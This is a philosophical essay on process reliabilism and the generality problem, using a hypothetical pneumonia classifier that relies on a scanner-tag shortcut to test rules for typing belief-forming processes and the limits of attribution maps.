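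A defender could deny that every picture between a 2 and a 7 is realistic, which would let the classifier switch labels among the unrealistic ones. Hornischer also has a more general theorem that replaces this assumption with other principles. He thinks that letting the allowed distance vary from picture to picture makes the standard too weak, and he finds a probabilistic version more promising. That seems right, since a classifier has to switch labels somewhere and a few unstable borderline cases shouldn't disqualify it. But a standard that tolerates a few failures needs a way to measure how many there are, which again raises the question of how to weight the inputs.

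### The no-free-lunch theorem

A result in machine learning can seem to show that all classifiers are equally unreliable over a wide enough range. A learning algorithm takes training data and produces a classifier. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) showed that, loosely speaking, for any two learning algorithms there are "as many" possible truths on which the first does better as on which the second does. This holds even if one algorithm chooses the method that did best on held-out data and the other chooses the method that did worst.

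Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, state the theorem precisely. Suppose there are two labels, 0 and 1, and a finite or countable set of possible inputs, which may occur with any frequencies. For each input *x*, choose the probability that its label is 1 at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Call this way of choosing labels *U*. Then draw a training sample *T*, run the learning algorithm *A* on it, and let *L* be the resulting classifier's error rate on inputs outside the sample. For every algorithm *A*,

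average of *L*, over all labelings from *U* and all samples *T* = 1/2

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the idea with bowls of oatmeal that can be hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. An algorithm has learned whether six of them are tasty and must predict the other two. There are four ways those two could turn out. Whatever the algorithm predicts, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases, and neither right in the fourth. If all four are equally likely, its average error is one half. The theorem applies when every mistake counts the same. Wolpert notes that some algorithms have an advantage when errors are scored in other ways, such as by squaring them.

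Wolpert's theorem averages over different possible correct labels for the inputs, whereas a reliabilist who uses plausible inputs keeps the correct labels fixed and averages over the inputs. Whether a given patient has pneumonia is already settled, and the reliabilist wants to know how often C is right about patients like that. C can be right 85 per cent of the time in every hospital without contradicting the theorem. The theorem therefore doesn't support the premise that almost every classifier is unreliable over all possible inputs.

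Sterkenburg and Grünwald also object to weighting all labelings equally. If every labeling is equally likely, an algorithm can't infer anything about the unseen labels from the ones it has seen, so the theorem describes a world in which learning is impossible. They argue that the burden is on Wolpert to justify this assumption, not on his critics to disprove it. Wolpert said he wasn't claiming that all algorithms do equally well in practice.

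They illustrate the point by comparing two methods of choosing from a fixed list of rules. The first takes the rule with the fewest mistakes on the training data, and the second takes the one with the most. Suppose the list has a million rules and there are 10,000 independent training cases. On average, the first method's error rate will be at most √(ln(1,000,000)/20,000), or about 2.6 percentage points, above that of the best rule on the list, and the second method's will be at most 2.6 points below that of the worst. These bounds hold whatever distribution the cases come from. They are compatible with Wolpert's theorem only because, under his weights, even the best rule usually does little better than guessing, and the worst little worse.

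A weaker claim holds without the equal weights. Every algorithm that uses only data learns badly in some situation where another algorithm learns well. A reliabilist who treats the training procedure as the process therefore can't expect any procedure to succeed everywhere, and has to say which situations count toward reliability.

The theorem also helps explain why equal weights hurt S but not C. Giving every value of *p* the same weight makes the tag as likely to mislead as to help, and Wolpert's weights do this to every feature at once. C keeps its 85 per cent because we varied what the tag indicates but not what the signs in the lungs indicate. If we also let those signs mean health as often as disease, C would fall to 50 per cent too. The wide range favors C only if there is a good reason to treat the tag and the signs in the lungs differently.

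### What counts as plausible

Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote (2023) build this choice into their definition of robustness. They count one thing as robust to changes in another if changes within a stated domain don't alter it by more than a stated tolerance. For example, if the tolerance is 5 percentage points, S's accuracy is robust to changes in *p* between 0.90 and 0.95. If the domain extends down to 0.10, S's accuracy isn't robust, because it can fall by 85 points. Robustness isn't enough for reliability, since a coin flip is about equally accurate everywhere, but a reliabilist could require high accuracy as well.

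Freiesleben and Grote think a domain that includes every possible change makes little sense, and they cite the no-free-lunch theorems as evidence that every model does badly on some distribution. A simpler argument gives the same conclusion for any imperfect classifier, since one can always build a distribution out of the classifier's own mistakes. As Grote and colleagues summarize the view, the context determines which changes are reasonable to expect, and how serious errors would be determines how much loss of accuracy is acceptable. This works well for an engineer who knows where a model will be used, but a reliabilist who wants "plausible" to pick out one range for everyone needs a definition that doesn't depend on context.

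If plausible inputs are those that users will probably encounter, the reference class is again the deployment population. If they are those that look realistic to an expert, the class includes adversarial scans with changes that experts can't see, and we still don't know how much weight those scans should get.

We could expose every shortcut by counting an input as plausible if we can get it from a real scan by changing anything except the signs of disease. Scans with swapped tags would then be plausible, and S would fail. But this definition assumes that a classifier should rely on the signs of disease, which is the intended solution, so it can't explain why that solution is better.

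Judgments about plausibility can also favor the shortcut. Buijsman discusses one of Graham's examples, in which young birds recognize a parent by the red spot on its beak. He considers a slightly different beak shape plausible, but not a green spot, and says we shouldn't consider green spots because the birds rely on red. By the same reasoning, we shouldn't swap the tags when we judge S, because S relies on them.

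Causation may offer a better definition. Liu and colleagues describe a spurious correlation as a non-causal one that is present in the training data and changes in the test data. This doesn't quite fit the tag, since the disease helps cause it. The patient coughs, so a nurse suspects pneumonia and chooses scanner A. The important difference between the tag and the X-ray signs of pneumonia seems to be how easily their connection to the disease could break. A manager can change how staff assign scanners by sending an email, but not how pneumonia looks on an X-ray. So a reliabilist could count an input as plausible if it could result from known kinds of change. That depends on facts about hospitals and lungs, and it doesn't require deciding beforehand which features a classifier ought to use.

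This seems to be the most promising definition, but it is often hard to apply. Grote and colleagues point out that people usually know only some of the causes at work, so outside the clearest shortcut cases it can be difficult to tell whether relying on a correlation makes a model more or less robust. Known kinds of change would also affect C. A new scanner might make the pale patches fainter, and a new strain of pneumonia might look different on an X-ray. To get a percentage, the reliabilist still has to decide how many hospitals with a new strain to count for each one with a new way of assigning scanners.

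## Narrow process types and the collapse of reliability into truth

S's accuracy over a wide range of cases depends on the mix, because the cases differ in ways that affect it. If all the cases in a class were alike in these respects, reweighting them would make no difference. This suggests narrowing the class until its members are alike. Epistemologists who have tried this have mostly restricted the process type rather than the range, but the arithmetic is the same either way.

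### Reichenbach's rule and Salmon's rule

In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed finding the probability of a single event from the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For example, a man may be both a 40-year-old American and a heavy smoker, and the two groups have different survival rates. To find the probability that he will be alive in 15 years, Reichenbach would use the survival rate of 40-year-old American men who smoke heavily, if there are enough records of them.

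*The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (Buchholz 2023) illustrates the difficulty with an American court case. In 1991 officers at a New York airport caught Charles Shonubi with 427.7 grams of heroin. He had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and the court needed to estimate the total amount he had smuggled. The first estimate multiplied 427.7 by eight, giving about 3.4 kilograms, which in effect used a reference class containing only Shonubi. That judgment did not stand because it lacked "specific evidence". The next estimate used data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport between his first and last trips. It is unclear why the 117 were a better reference class than all smugglers at that airport, or Nigerian smugglers at any airport. Shonubi was also a toll collector, and using toll collectors as the class would presumably have given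 a very low estimate.

There may also be no narrowest class. Buchholz repeats Hájek's objection that men who weigh more than 80 kilograms and men with dark hair are both narrower classes than men, but neither contains the other. If nobody has data on dark-haired men over 80 kilograms, Reichenbach's rule doesn't choose between the two classes. A reliabilist has a further reason to dislike the rule, because it depends on which statistics people have recorded, and a radiologist's justification shouldn't depend on which records her hospital keeps.

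Wesley Salmon's rule, from 1971, doesn't always favor the narrower class. It splits a class only by features that make a difference to the outcome. In a class *T*, a feature *F* is statistically relevant to an outcome if

P(outcome | *T* and *F*) ≠ P(outcome | *T*)

where the bar means "given". A class is homogeneous if no feature is statistically relevant within it, and Salmon's rule is to use the broadest homogeneous class that contains the case. Smoking affects survival, so we should separate smokers from non-smokers. If the day of the week on which a man was born makes no difference, we should leave it out, because splitting by it would waste data.

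### Beebe's version for process types

The philosopher James Beebe applied this idea to the generality problem in 2004, taking the outcome to be a true belief. A feature *F* of some processes of type *T* is then statistically relevant if

P(true belief | type *T* and *F*) ≠ P(true belief | type *T*)

The feature *F* matters if processes with it have a different reliability from *T* as a whole. Beebe first requires the processes in a type to share an algorithm and a cognitive architecture, which still leaves many candidate types. The relevant type is the broadest homogeneous one among them.

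When Smith looks at her maple, good light and a short viewing distance make her way of recognizing trees more reliable, so both belong in the process type. The day of the week and her clean Converse shoes presumably make no difference, so they are left out. Beebe's rule gives these results without appealing to whether Smith has good evidence, which makes it unusually faithful to reliabilism.

Beebe's rule also seems to help with S. A radiologist at the small hospital had good reason to reject the 90.5 per cent figure for the whole network, but it was unclear how far she should narrow the group. If we let the hospital count as a feature of the process, it is statistically relevant, since S is right 95 per cent of the time at one site and 50 per cent at the other. Under the rule, we should split by hospital and keep splitting until no further feature changes S's accuracy.

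### Dutant and Olsson's dilemma

Goldman wondered whether there would always be a class that met Beebe's standard. Dutant and Olsson proved that when there is one, the result is worse. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose Beebe's rule selects type *T* for a belief that happens to be true.
2. Let *T*+ contain just those processes in *T* that produced true beliefs. The reliability of *T*+ is 100 per cent.
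3. If *T* were less than 100 per cent reliable, belonging to *T*+ would be statistically relevant, so *T* would not be homogeneous.
4. The rule selects only homogeneous types, so *T* is 100 per cent reliable.

The same argument, with a type *T*− for the false beliefs, shows that any type selected for a false belief is 0 per cent reliable. So the rule either selects no type or assigns every true belief to a type that is 100 per cent reliable and every false belief to one that is 0 per cent reliable. A wishful thinker who happens to be right either gets no verdict or counts as justified. Beebe's condition about algorithms doesn't prevent this, because every process in *T*+ uses the same algorithm as the rest of *T*.

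This is the single-case problem, except that the types can have thousands of members. It also makes reliability trivial, because knowing that a belief was reliably formed would amount to knowing only that it was true.

Dutant and Olsson consider two ways to make Beebe's notion of relevance less sensitive. The first counts a feature only if it moves reliability across the threshold for justification. But if *T* is below the threshold and contains any true beliefs, *T*+ is above it, and if *T* is above the threshold and contains any false beliefs, *T*− is below it. The second ignores small differences in reliability, for example those under 30 percentage points. If *T* is 80 per cent reliable, the 20-point difference from *T*+ is then ignored, but the 80-point difference from *T*− still counts. Any minimum difference below 50 points fails in this way, because a type that contains both true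 and false beliefs is always at least 50 points from 0 or from 100.

### Banning features that mention the outcome

Salmon had anticipated this problem and ruled out any class whose members can't be identified without knowing the outcome in question, but Beebe left out this rule. In Salmon's example, someone draws balls from an urn and wants the probability of red. The classes "draws that follow a red ball" and "draws made with the left hand" are acceptable, but "draws of a red ball" is not. The rule also excludes *T*+ and *T*−, because nobody can say which processes belong to them without knowing which beliefs are true, and step 3 then fails.

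Dutant and Olsson reply with a careless version of Smith, who calls any tree with fairly big leaves a maple. Her belief is unjustified even when she is right. But she is right much more often when maples are nearby, so being near maples is statistically relevant. Someone might object that this feature indirectly mentions the outcome. Dutant and Olsson offer other features that are harder to dismiss, such as being where maples stood a few seconds ago, or being near DNA with a chemical structure that only maples have.

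They think rewording the ban would not solve the problem. Salmon wanted the probability of a single event, and it makes sense to use everything relevant to that. Applied to beliefs, his rule gives the probability that Smith is correct in this particular case, which is high in a maple wood however bad her method is.

An example from Lyons makes the same point without depending on the surroundings. Suppose someone multiplies two numbers by adding them. Asked for 2 × 2, he correctly answers 4. Lyons thinks he is plainly unjustified, because the same procedure produces the rest of his answers. Among the 100 ordered pairs of digits from 0 to 9, adding gives the right product only for 0 and 0 and for 2 and 2, so it is 2 per cent reliable. Yet "both numbers are 2" is a statistically relevant feature, and we can check whether it holds without knowing any multiplication. Salmon's ban therefore allows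 us to use it to narrow the process type, and the narrower type that contains this belief is 100 per cent reliable.

Lyons also accepts the reverse consequence. If a birdwatcher's method is mostly good, her beliefs are well justified even about a species it always gets wrong. A reliabilist who judges methods by their general record has to accept something like this, though it may sound odd.

Restricting the eligible types to natural kinds, roughly the categories that appear in scientific laws, would exclude *T*+ and perhaps "near maples" as well. Dutant and Olsson object that different sciences sort the same processes differently, so a belief might belong to one homogeneous psychological type and another homogeneous neurological type. If the processes belonging to both also formed an eligible type, it would have to be exactly as reliable as each of the larger types, so those two would be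 equally reliable. But the overlap may not be a natural kind in any science, and then the two types can have different reliabilities. For S, the restriction would also remove the split that made Beebe's rule attractive, because "scans from the small hospital" is hardly a natural kind.

### Kampa's repair and Tolly's reply

In *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, Kampa accepts that Beebe's rule collapses but thinks a further condition can save it. A narrower type is admissible only if its processes solve a narrower kind of problem, use a narrower procedure or run on a narrower kind of system. Suppose a process has produced three true beliefs and two false ones. The true ones don't differ from the false ones in any of these three respects, so the relevant type includes all five and is 60 per cent reliable. The type can't be narrowed by date or place either, because neither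 narrows the problem, the procedure or the system.

The process type also seems to leave out lighting, which would be a serious loss. Kampa answers that the kind of problem depends partly on the inputs. If Smith sees a duck in sunshine and Jones sees one in fog, they receive different visual inputs, so they are solving different kinds of problem and their beliefs belong to different types.

Tolly (2019) argues in *Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem* that this proposal is no better off than Beebe's. On one reading it types processes far too narrowly, and on another it leaves unclear what reliabilism implies about justification.

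The multiplication example shows how the types could become too narrow. If a smaller set of inputs makes a problem narrower, then "multiplying 2 by 2" is a narrower problem than "multiplying two digits". Adding the two numbers gives the right answer every time, so the man's belief is again perfectly reliable. Kampa suggests in a note that inputs need not be finer than the concepts a person applies to what she perceives. This would stop someone from treating every shade of purple as a separate input, but it would not rule out "multiplying 2 by 2", because anyone who can multiply has the concept of two. To block the example, Kampa would have to say which differences between inputs change the problem, and that is close to the question the rule was supposed to answer.

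### Splitting the scans

The scanner tag example shows how much the ban on mentioning truth achieves. At the first hospital, half the patients have the disease, and the tag agrees with the diagnosis 95 per cent of the time. Suppose that, among patients with the same diagnosis, C's accuracy does not depend on the tag.

| How we split the scans | Group | Share of scans | Accuracy of S |
|---|---|---|---|
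| No split | All scans | 100% | 95% |
| By whether tag and diagnosis agree | Agree | 95% | 100% |
| | Disagree | 5% | 0% |
| By the tag alone | Scanner A | 50% | 95% |
| | Scanner B | 50% | 95% |
| By whether C gives the same label as S | Same | 81.5% | 99.1% |
| | Different | 18.5% | 77.0% |

The first split produces the collapse that Dutant and Olsson describe. The ban rules out this split because we can't make it without knowing the diagnosis.

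Anyone can split the scans by the tag alone, but here that doesn't change S's reliability. S is right with probability *p* in both groups, whatever *p* is, because the disease is present in half of all scans. If only 100 patients in 1,000 had the disease, the tag would become relevant. At *p* = 0.95, S would be right about 95 of the 140 scans from scanner A (68 per cent) and 855 of the 860 from scanner B (99 per cent). Salmon's rule would then treat believing S's "disease" and believing its "healthy" as different types, which seems right. So if the tag were the only feature available, the ban would work well.

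But scans contain much more than a tag. The last two rows of the table split the scans by whether C, which uses the lungs, gives the same label as S. This split also requires no knowledge of the diagnosis. A radiologist who believes S's "disease" label is then using a process that is 99.1 per cent reliable if C would give the same label and 77.0 per cent reliable if it wouldn't, although she hasn't looked at the lungs and S doesn't use them. She is like the careless Smith, whose method becomes more reliable when there happen to be maples around.

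Better readings of the lungs would widen the gap between the figures. Suppose that each scan contains enough detail to settle the diagnosis, even if no doctor can yet see how. Then the scans that S gets right differ in their pixels from those it gets wrong, and in principle someone could list the two sets of pixel patterns without using the word "disease". S is 100 per cent reliable on the first set and 0 per cent on the second. The ban therefore doesn't prevent the collapse, because it excludes only one way of describing these sets.

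A defender could extend the ban to any set that coincides with the true outputs, however we describe it. That would also forbid "both numbers are 2 or both are 0", as it should. But it would sometimes forbid ordinary, useful restrictions too. For example, if a model read every adult's scan correctly and every child's incorrectly, the ban would forbid the restriction to adults' scans. It would also still allow sets on which S is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

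The collapse is incomplete if scans don't determine the diagnosis. If identical scans come from sick patients 70 per cent of the time, S's output "disease" is 70 per cent reliable for those patients, and no feature of the scan can raise or lower that figure. But blood tests, temperature charts and any other information that bears on the diagnosis can split this class of patients further, until there is nothing more to know about the patient.

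We could instead allow only features that S uses. S uses only the tag, so the lungs and the blood tests become irrelevant, and reliability no longer collapses into truth. But the hospital also becomes irrelevant, so we again need a range to decide whether S is 95 or 50 per cent reliable.

The narrowing could also stop at what people know. Salmon distinguished classes that no feature splits from classes that no feature *known* to be relevant splits. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, point out that nobody can find or even verify a class of the first kind with finite data, because every possible way of dividing it would have to be ruled out. The second kind is more practical, but before anyone noticed that S did worse at the small hospital, the class would have been the whole network, with a reliability of 90.5 per cent. A doctor at the small hospital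 would have lost her justification on the day someone published an audit, even if S had been guessing about her patients all along. That brings the theory close to evidentialism again.

### Propensities and deep networks

Appealing to propensities, as Alston and Durán do, instead of counting actual successes doesn't by itself avoid the collapse, because it doesn't tell us which class of scans to use. Hájek argues that the reference class problem isn't limited to frequency theories of probability, and that versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations have their own forms of it. In S's case, we still have to choose between its propensity to be right about scans with tag A, scans with tag A and a pale patch, or this scan in particular.

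In practice, engineers run out of data long before reliability collapses into truth. Twenty yes-or-no features divide scans into 1,048,576 possible classes. A hospital with 100,000 archived scans would have no scans in most of these classes. This is the trade-off in Reichenbach's rule, where narrower classes fit the patient better but contain fewer cases to learn from.

Buchholz argues that deep neural networks can sometimes escape it. Traditional statistical methods tend to overfit when they keep too many features, and dropping some risks losing relevant ones. Deep networks can take in thousands of features, such as the color of every pixel, fit the training data perfectly and still predict new cases well. Buchholz attributes this to how they are trained. Training keeps adjusting the network as long as doing so reduces error, which should bring in every relevant feature. It also favors simple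 solutions, in which irrelevant features get little or no weight. The network would then use all and only the relevant features, as Salmon's rule requires.

He limits the claim to prediction from data with many features, and mentions that training can stop short of the best solution. Roth and Tolbert reject even the limited claim, because equally accurate networks often disagree about individual cases. For example, S and C are both 85 per cent accurate at *p* = 0.85, but they give different labels to 25.5 per cent of scans. If each had found the right class for every patient, they should agree. Roth and Tolbert think such disagreements can help improve models that make predictions about many people, using a method called multicalibration, but they don't think this settles the right class for one person.

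Shortcuts cause a different problem for Buchholz. He holds that when the goal is prediction, predictive relevance alone makes a feature suitable, whether or not it means anything to people. By that standard, the scanner tag is suitable at the first hospital, and a network trained there must use it if it uses all and only the relevant features. His argument assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, so a reliabilist can't use it to decide which hospitals count.

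Even within the first hospital, low error doesn't guarantee that a network uses every relevant feature. The lungs are relevant there, since S is right 99.1 per cent of the time when C agrees with it and only 77.0 per cent when C doesn't. But 77.0 is still well above 50, so always following the tag would produce the fewest mistakes, even with C's reading available. Using the lungs would therefore not improve the network's score in training that counts only mistakes. Most training also rewards a network for being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, and using the lungs would help with that. The network's labels would still be the same as S's, and 90 per cent of them would be wrong at a hospital where the tag agreed with the diagnosis 10 per cent of the time.

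Suppose, finally, that the builders collect scans from both hospitals and add the hospital's name as a feature. The network can then learn to follow the tag at the first hospital and reverse it at the second, which makes it 95 per cent accurate at the first and 90 per cent at the second. It is more accurate than C at both without using the lungs, and either hospital could remove this advantage by changing how it assigns its scanners.

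## Typing the process by how the classifier computes

Rules that sort processes by their success rate can end up sorting them by whether each one produced a true belief. To avoid this, a reliabilist could group processes by what happened between the input and the belief, and only then count how many of the resulting beliefs are true. This looks promising for shortcuts, because following a scanner tag and examining the lungs are very different ways to reach a diagnosis.

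### Algorithms and parameters

Lyons has worked out this approach in detail. He defines an algorithm as a step-by-step procedure for mapping inputs to outputs, where each step is itself such a mapping. Someone can multiply two numbers by looking up the answer in a table, by adding one number to itself repeatedly, or by the digit-by-digit method children learn at school. These are different algorithms that give the same answers. A complete description of an algorithm breaks down its steps until the hardware can carry out each one directly.

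A person may use the same algorithm to recognize a tree at noon and at dusk, though her belief at dusk seems less justified. Lyons therefore adds parameters, which are general psychological variables that systematically affect processing across a wide range of inputs. Examples are the contrast in the image on the retina, how the person distributes her attention, and her mood. A variable counts as a parameter for a given algorithm only if there are psychological laws about its effects on processing and at least one of them governs that algorithm. His rule is then:

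Two process tokens belong to the same relevant type if and only if they have the same complete algorithmic characterization and the same parameter values.

For Smith and her maple, the rule gives a process type something like recognizing natural objects by sight, with a certain contrast, image size and spread of attention. The window pane isn't part of the type unless it is frosted or stained, because clear glass doesn't change how she processes what she sees.

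Accuracy isn't a parameter, because whether an output is true makes no difference to the steps that lead to it, even though truth is statistically relevant in Beebe's sense. "Processes that produced true beliefs" is therefore no longer an eligible type, which blocks the collapse that Dutant and Olsson found in Beebe's rule. A parameter also doesn't have to affect accuracy. For someone who multiplies by repeated addition, the size of the numbers is a parameter because larger numbers take her longer, even if she is just as accurate with them.

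Some parameters vary continuously, so the same values may never recur and a type may have only one actual member. This seems to raise the single case problem again, but Lyons replies that having only one member would be a problem only if reliability meant an actual track record. A coin flipped once and then destroyed has a record of all heads or all tails, but it need not have been biased.

Lyons also has to stop algorithms from becoming too narrow. We can write any mapping as a list of inputs and outputs and cut the list in two, so recognizing dogs could always count as a different algorithm from recognizing cats. He answers with a condition on the underlying mechanism. A mapping is "unitary" for a mechanism if the mechanism can compute it and no smaller part of the mechanism could compute any portion of it alone. Roughly, a person uses one algorithm to recognize both dogs and cats if no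 injury could destroy her ability to recognize dogs without also destroying her ability to recognize cats.

### Problems, evidence and everyday verbs

Before Beebe brings in statistical relevance, he requires all members of a process type to solve the same kind of information-processing problem, use the same procedure and share a cognitive architecture. Multiplying from a table and multiplying by repeated addition solve the same problem by different procedures, so they belong to different types. Lyons objects that Beebe gives no way to tell when two procedures are the same, so we can't say whether the procedure someone uses for 7 × 8 is one she could use for other numbers.

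The philosopher Juan Comesaña types processes by evidence instead. If someone believes *p* on the basis of evidence *E*, the relevant type is "producing a belief that *p* based on *E*". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that evidentialists also need an account of what it is to base a belief on evidence, so they can't object when reliabilists use the same notion.

This typing has trouble with a man who multiplies by adding. He believes that 2 × 2 is 4 because he has worked out that 2 + 2 is 4. Every belief of that type is true, since 2 × 2 is always 4, so the type is perfectly reliable and he counts as justified. Lyons objects more generally that Comesaña ignores how a person gets from the evidence to the belief and how well the same mechanism works with other contents.

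Another proposal is to type a belief-forming process by how people ordinarily describe it. Conee and Feldman doubted that people would settle on one type unless the conversation had already supplied it. Olsson (2016), in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, predicted that they would, based on research into how people name objects. People shown a kitchen chair usually call it a chair, rather than furniture or a kitchen chair. In one study by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues, at least 530 of 540 responses used the word at this middle level. The usual explanation is that such words balance economy against information. "Chair" implies legs, a seat and a back, while "furniture" implies almost nothing and "kitchen chair" adds little. Olsson expects people to settle on "seeing" in the same way when they describe how someone formed a belief.

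Martin Jönsson tested this idea in three experiments, reported in *A Reliabilism Built on Cognitive Convergence* (2013). He showed people clips in which characters reached various conclusions, and asked how the characters had arrived at them. People tended to choose the same verbs, although nothing in the task suggested which to use. Their estimates of these processes' reliability also correlated very strongly with their judgments about whether the characters' beliefs were justified.

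That is good evidence against Conee and Feldman's prediction but weaker support for Olsson's explanation, because Jönsson (2015), in *Linguistic Convergence in Verbs for Belief-forming Processes*, found that these verbs don't form neat hierarchies, as "furniture" and "chair" do, and that people don't associate them with long lists of features.

Goldman raised a different worry in correspondence with Olsson. Suppose John sees Susan from across a room with something partly blocking his view. Seeing is reliable, but seeing a partly hidden person isn't. If only her body is hidden, the still narrower process of seeing a partly hidden person whose face is visible is reliable again. Olsson's rule for such cases, which Lyons quotes, selects the broadest category that gets the same verdict, reliable or unreliable, as the most specific category the event belongs to. For John that would be "seeing".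 Lyons objects that unless there is a limit on how specific categories can be, the most specific one contains only this event, so the verdict again depends on whether the belief is true. Olsson could reply that people don't keep a category in mind for every event, but he would then need to say which categories they do keep.

Lyons also points out that a theory of how people judge justification may not be a theory of justification itself. People may agree on "seeing" because they know little about vision.

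### Believing what the system says

Buijsman applied all of these proposals to a user who sees only a classifier's output and believes it. Her evidence is always that the system reported a certain label, so Comesaña's typing doesn't depend on how the system arrived at it. Buijsman expects that people asked how she formed her belief would say that the AI told her. On Lyons's rule, she goes through the same mental steps each time, and the factors that affect the system's accuracy don't affect her processing because she can't see them. Beebe's three conditions give the same result. Only his further appeal to statistical relevance separates the cases, and that appeal leads to the collapse.

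So each proposal gives roughly the type "believing what the system says", whether the system used the tag or the lungs. Comesaña's typing is a little finer, since it separates believing "disease" because the screen shows "disease" from believing "healthy" because it shows "healthy", but it still doesn't distinguish using the tag from using the lungs. The separation matters where the disease is rare, since S's "healthy" is then more reliable than its "disease".

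The type may even be too coarse to separate S from C. Lyons describes an uncle who believes what he hears on Fox News. The channel isn't part of the uncle's process type, although a special affinity for it would be, since that would make him readier to believe what he hears. Similarly, if two radiologists trust identical-looking screens to the same degree, the processes inside their heads are alike even if one screen shows S's labels and the other C's. On a theory that types processes only by what happens inside the head, the two beliefs would be equally justified no matter where their reliability was measured.

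This is a reason to include the network in the process. Sanford Goldberg's work on testimony, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, offers a precedent. Goldberg argues that if an informant's belief falls just short of being justified, a listener who accepts it isn't justified either, even though the listener processed the testimony perfectly well. The reliability of what happened in the informant's head matters too. A reliabilist could treat the classifier as the informant and consider how reliable its internal computation is.

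### Two processes in one network

S always uses the tag, so including the network separates it from C but doesn't divide S's own outputs. A mixed classifier is more interesting. Suppose that 60 per cent of scans have a tag and the rest have none. Classifier M follows the tag when there is one and otherwise reads the lungs as well as C does. Its accuracy at two hospitals is:

| Scans counted | Tag agrees with diagnosis 95% of the time | Tag agrees with diagnosis 10% of the time |
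|---|---|---|
| All scans | 91% | 40% |
| Tagged scans | 95% | 10% |
| Untagged scans | 85% | 85% |

If "believing M" is one type, a radiologist at the second hospital who believes M about an untagged scan is using a process that is right 40 per cent of the time. That seems unfair to her, since M classified the scan from the lungs and is right on 85 per cent of such scans. Treating M as two processes gives the better verdict, and it doesn't require sorting scans by whether M got them right.

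Whether M contains two algorithms depends on how we describe its steps. Buijsman says that an AI system follows the same steps for every input. This is true of an ordinary image network if the steps are the multiplications and additions it performs. But at that level S and C might also share an algorithm, since engineers could build both from the same layers and give them different weights, the numbers that training adjusts. To tell S and C apart, the description has to include what the weights do. Psychologists make finer distinctions even within a single brain, and widely agree that people have two routes for reading a word aloud, one that looks up the whole word in memory and another that converts letters to sounds.

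To look for two routes in a network, an engineer could adapt Lyons's lesion test by switching off groups of units, the network's small components, and seeing which abilities disappear. If switching off one group stops M from following tags but leaves its labels for untagged scans unchanged, and switching off another does the reverse, M has two separable mechanisms. They might still share the early layers that detect edges, just as both reading routes depend on the eyes.

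Taken strictly, though, Lyons's definition would count almost no network as unitary. Large networks often tolerate slight damage, so a network that loses one unit may still label most scans as before. The remaining units are then a smaller part of the mechanism that can compute part of the mapping, and under the definition a unitary mechanism has no such part. A usable test would have to look for damage that removes one ability and spares another, and someone would have to decide how much of the second ability must survive. If switching off a group of units cut M's accuracy from 95 to 60 per cent on tagged scans and from 85 to 80 on untagged ones, it would be hard to say whether M had one algorithm or two.

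The looser test still keeps reliability from collapsing into truth, at least for S. S responds only to the tag, and it is wrong when the tag doesn't match the diagnosis. Damage could change how S treats tag A or tag B, but it couldn't disable just the wrong answers, because nothing inside S differs between a sick patient and a healthy one who both have tag A.

A more serious difficulty is that two networks can compute differently but give every scan the same label. Suppose one version of M first checks for a tag. If it finds one, it follows the tag and never processes the lungs. Otherwise, it uses the lungs. Another version adds up points. Tag A adds 3, tag B subtracts 3, and the lungs add or subtract up to 2. The output is "disease" if the total is above zero. The lungs can never outweigh a tag, and they alone decide the label when there is no tag, so the two versions always give the same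 label.

Lyons discusses a similar arrangement in human vision. The brain estimates depth from several cues and combines the estimates, giving each a weight. He treats the weights as a parameter and includes every process causally relevant to the belief in its process type. On that account, the adding version seems to use one compound process for all scans, and that process is 40 per cent reliable at the second hospital. The switching version uses two processes, and the one for untagged scans is 85 per cent reliable there. Two radiologists at that hospital could accept the same label for the same untagged scan, but only the one with the switching version would be using a reliable process, even though the two versions label every scan the same way.

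Lyons thinks that how someone reaches a conclusion matters even when another method would have led to the same one. With people, this is plausible partly because a careful method and a sloppy one give different answers in other cases, but that reason doesn't apply here. A better reply is that the presence of a tag is itself a parameter, since it changes how much the lungs affect the classifier's output across a wide range of scans. Tagged and untagged scans would then belong to different types in both versions. But Lyons defines parameters by psychological laws, so someone applying his rule to networks would have to say what replaces those laws.

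### What attribution maps can show

To apply this to a real classifier, engineers need evidence of what the network does internally. They commonly get it from attribution maps, such as the heatmaps that exposed a classifier's reliance on the source tag in horse photographs. Maps that highlight the scanner tag on some scans and the lungs on others might look like direct evidence of two processes.

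Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, give a strong reason for caution. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of a dataset with 4,800 pictures of each animal. In the first, a translucent watermark was on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it was a shortcut. In the second, it was on half of each, and the third had no watermarks.

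The networks trained with the shortcut had an average AUC of 0.92 on new pictures with the same pattern. This fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, and to 0.86 when there were no watermarks. So they had learned to use the watermark, but they had also learned something about the animals, since ranking the pictures by the watermark alone would give an AUC of 0.80 on the first set and 0.50 on the other two. These networks are therefore real examples of mixed classifiers, though we can't tell from the scores whether they switch between the two sources of information or add them together.

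Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods, including two versions of the one behind the horse heatmaps. The watermark was bright in the maps for all the networks, including those that had never seen a watermark in training. If the maps showed what a network had learned, the watermark should have been much brighter for the networks that had learned to use it as a shortcut. Whether a test picture had a watermark explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in how much importance the methods gave that area, while whether the watermark had predicted the animal in training explained at most 3 per cent. A simple edge-finding filter that doesn't use a trained network produced similar maps.

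The watermark may have disturbed the outputs even of networks that were new to it, since their average AUC fell from 0.90 on clean pictures to 0.85 on pictures with the shortcut pattern. A network can also use a watermark without treating it as a clue to the label. Clark and colleagues note that it may need to detect the watermark to subtract it and recover the picture underneath. Subtracting a watermark and using it as a clue are very different steps for the purpose of typing processes, but both could make the same pixels bright. A map can therefore help researchers decide where to look, but it can't establish which algorithm is running, let alone whether there are two.

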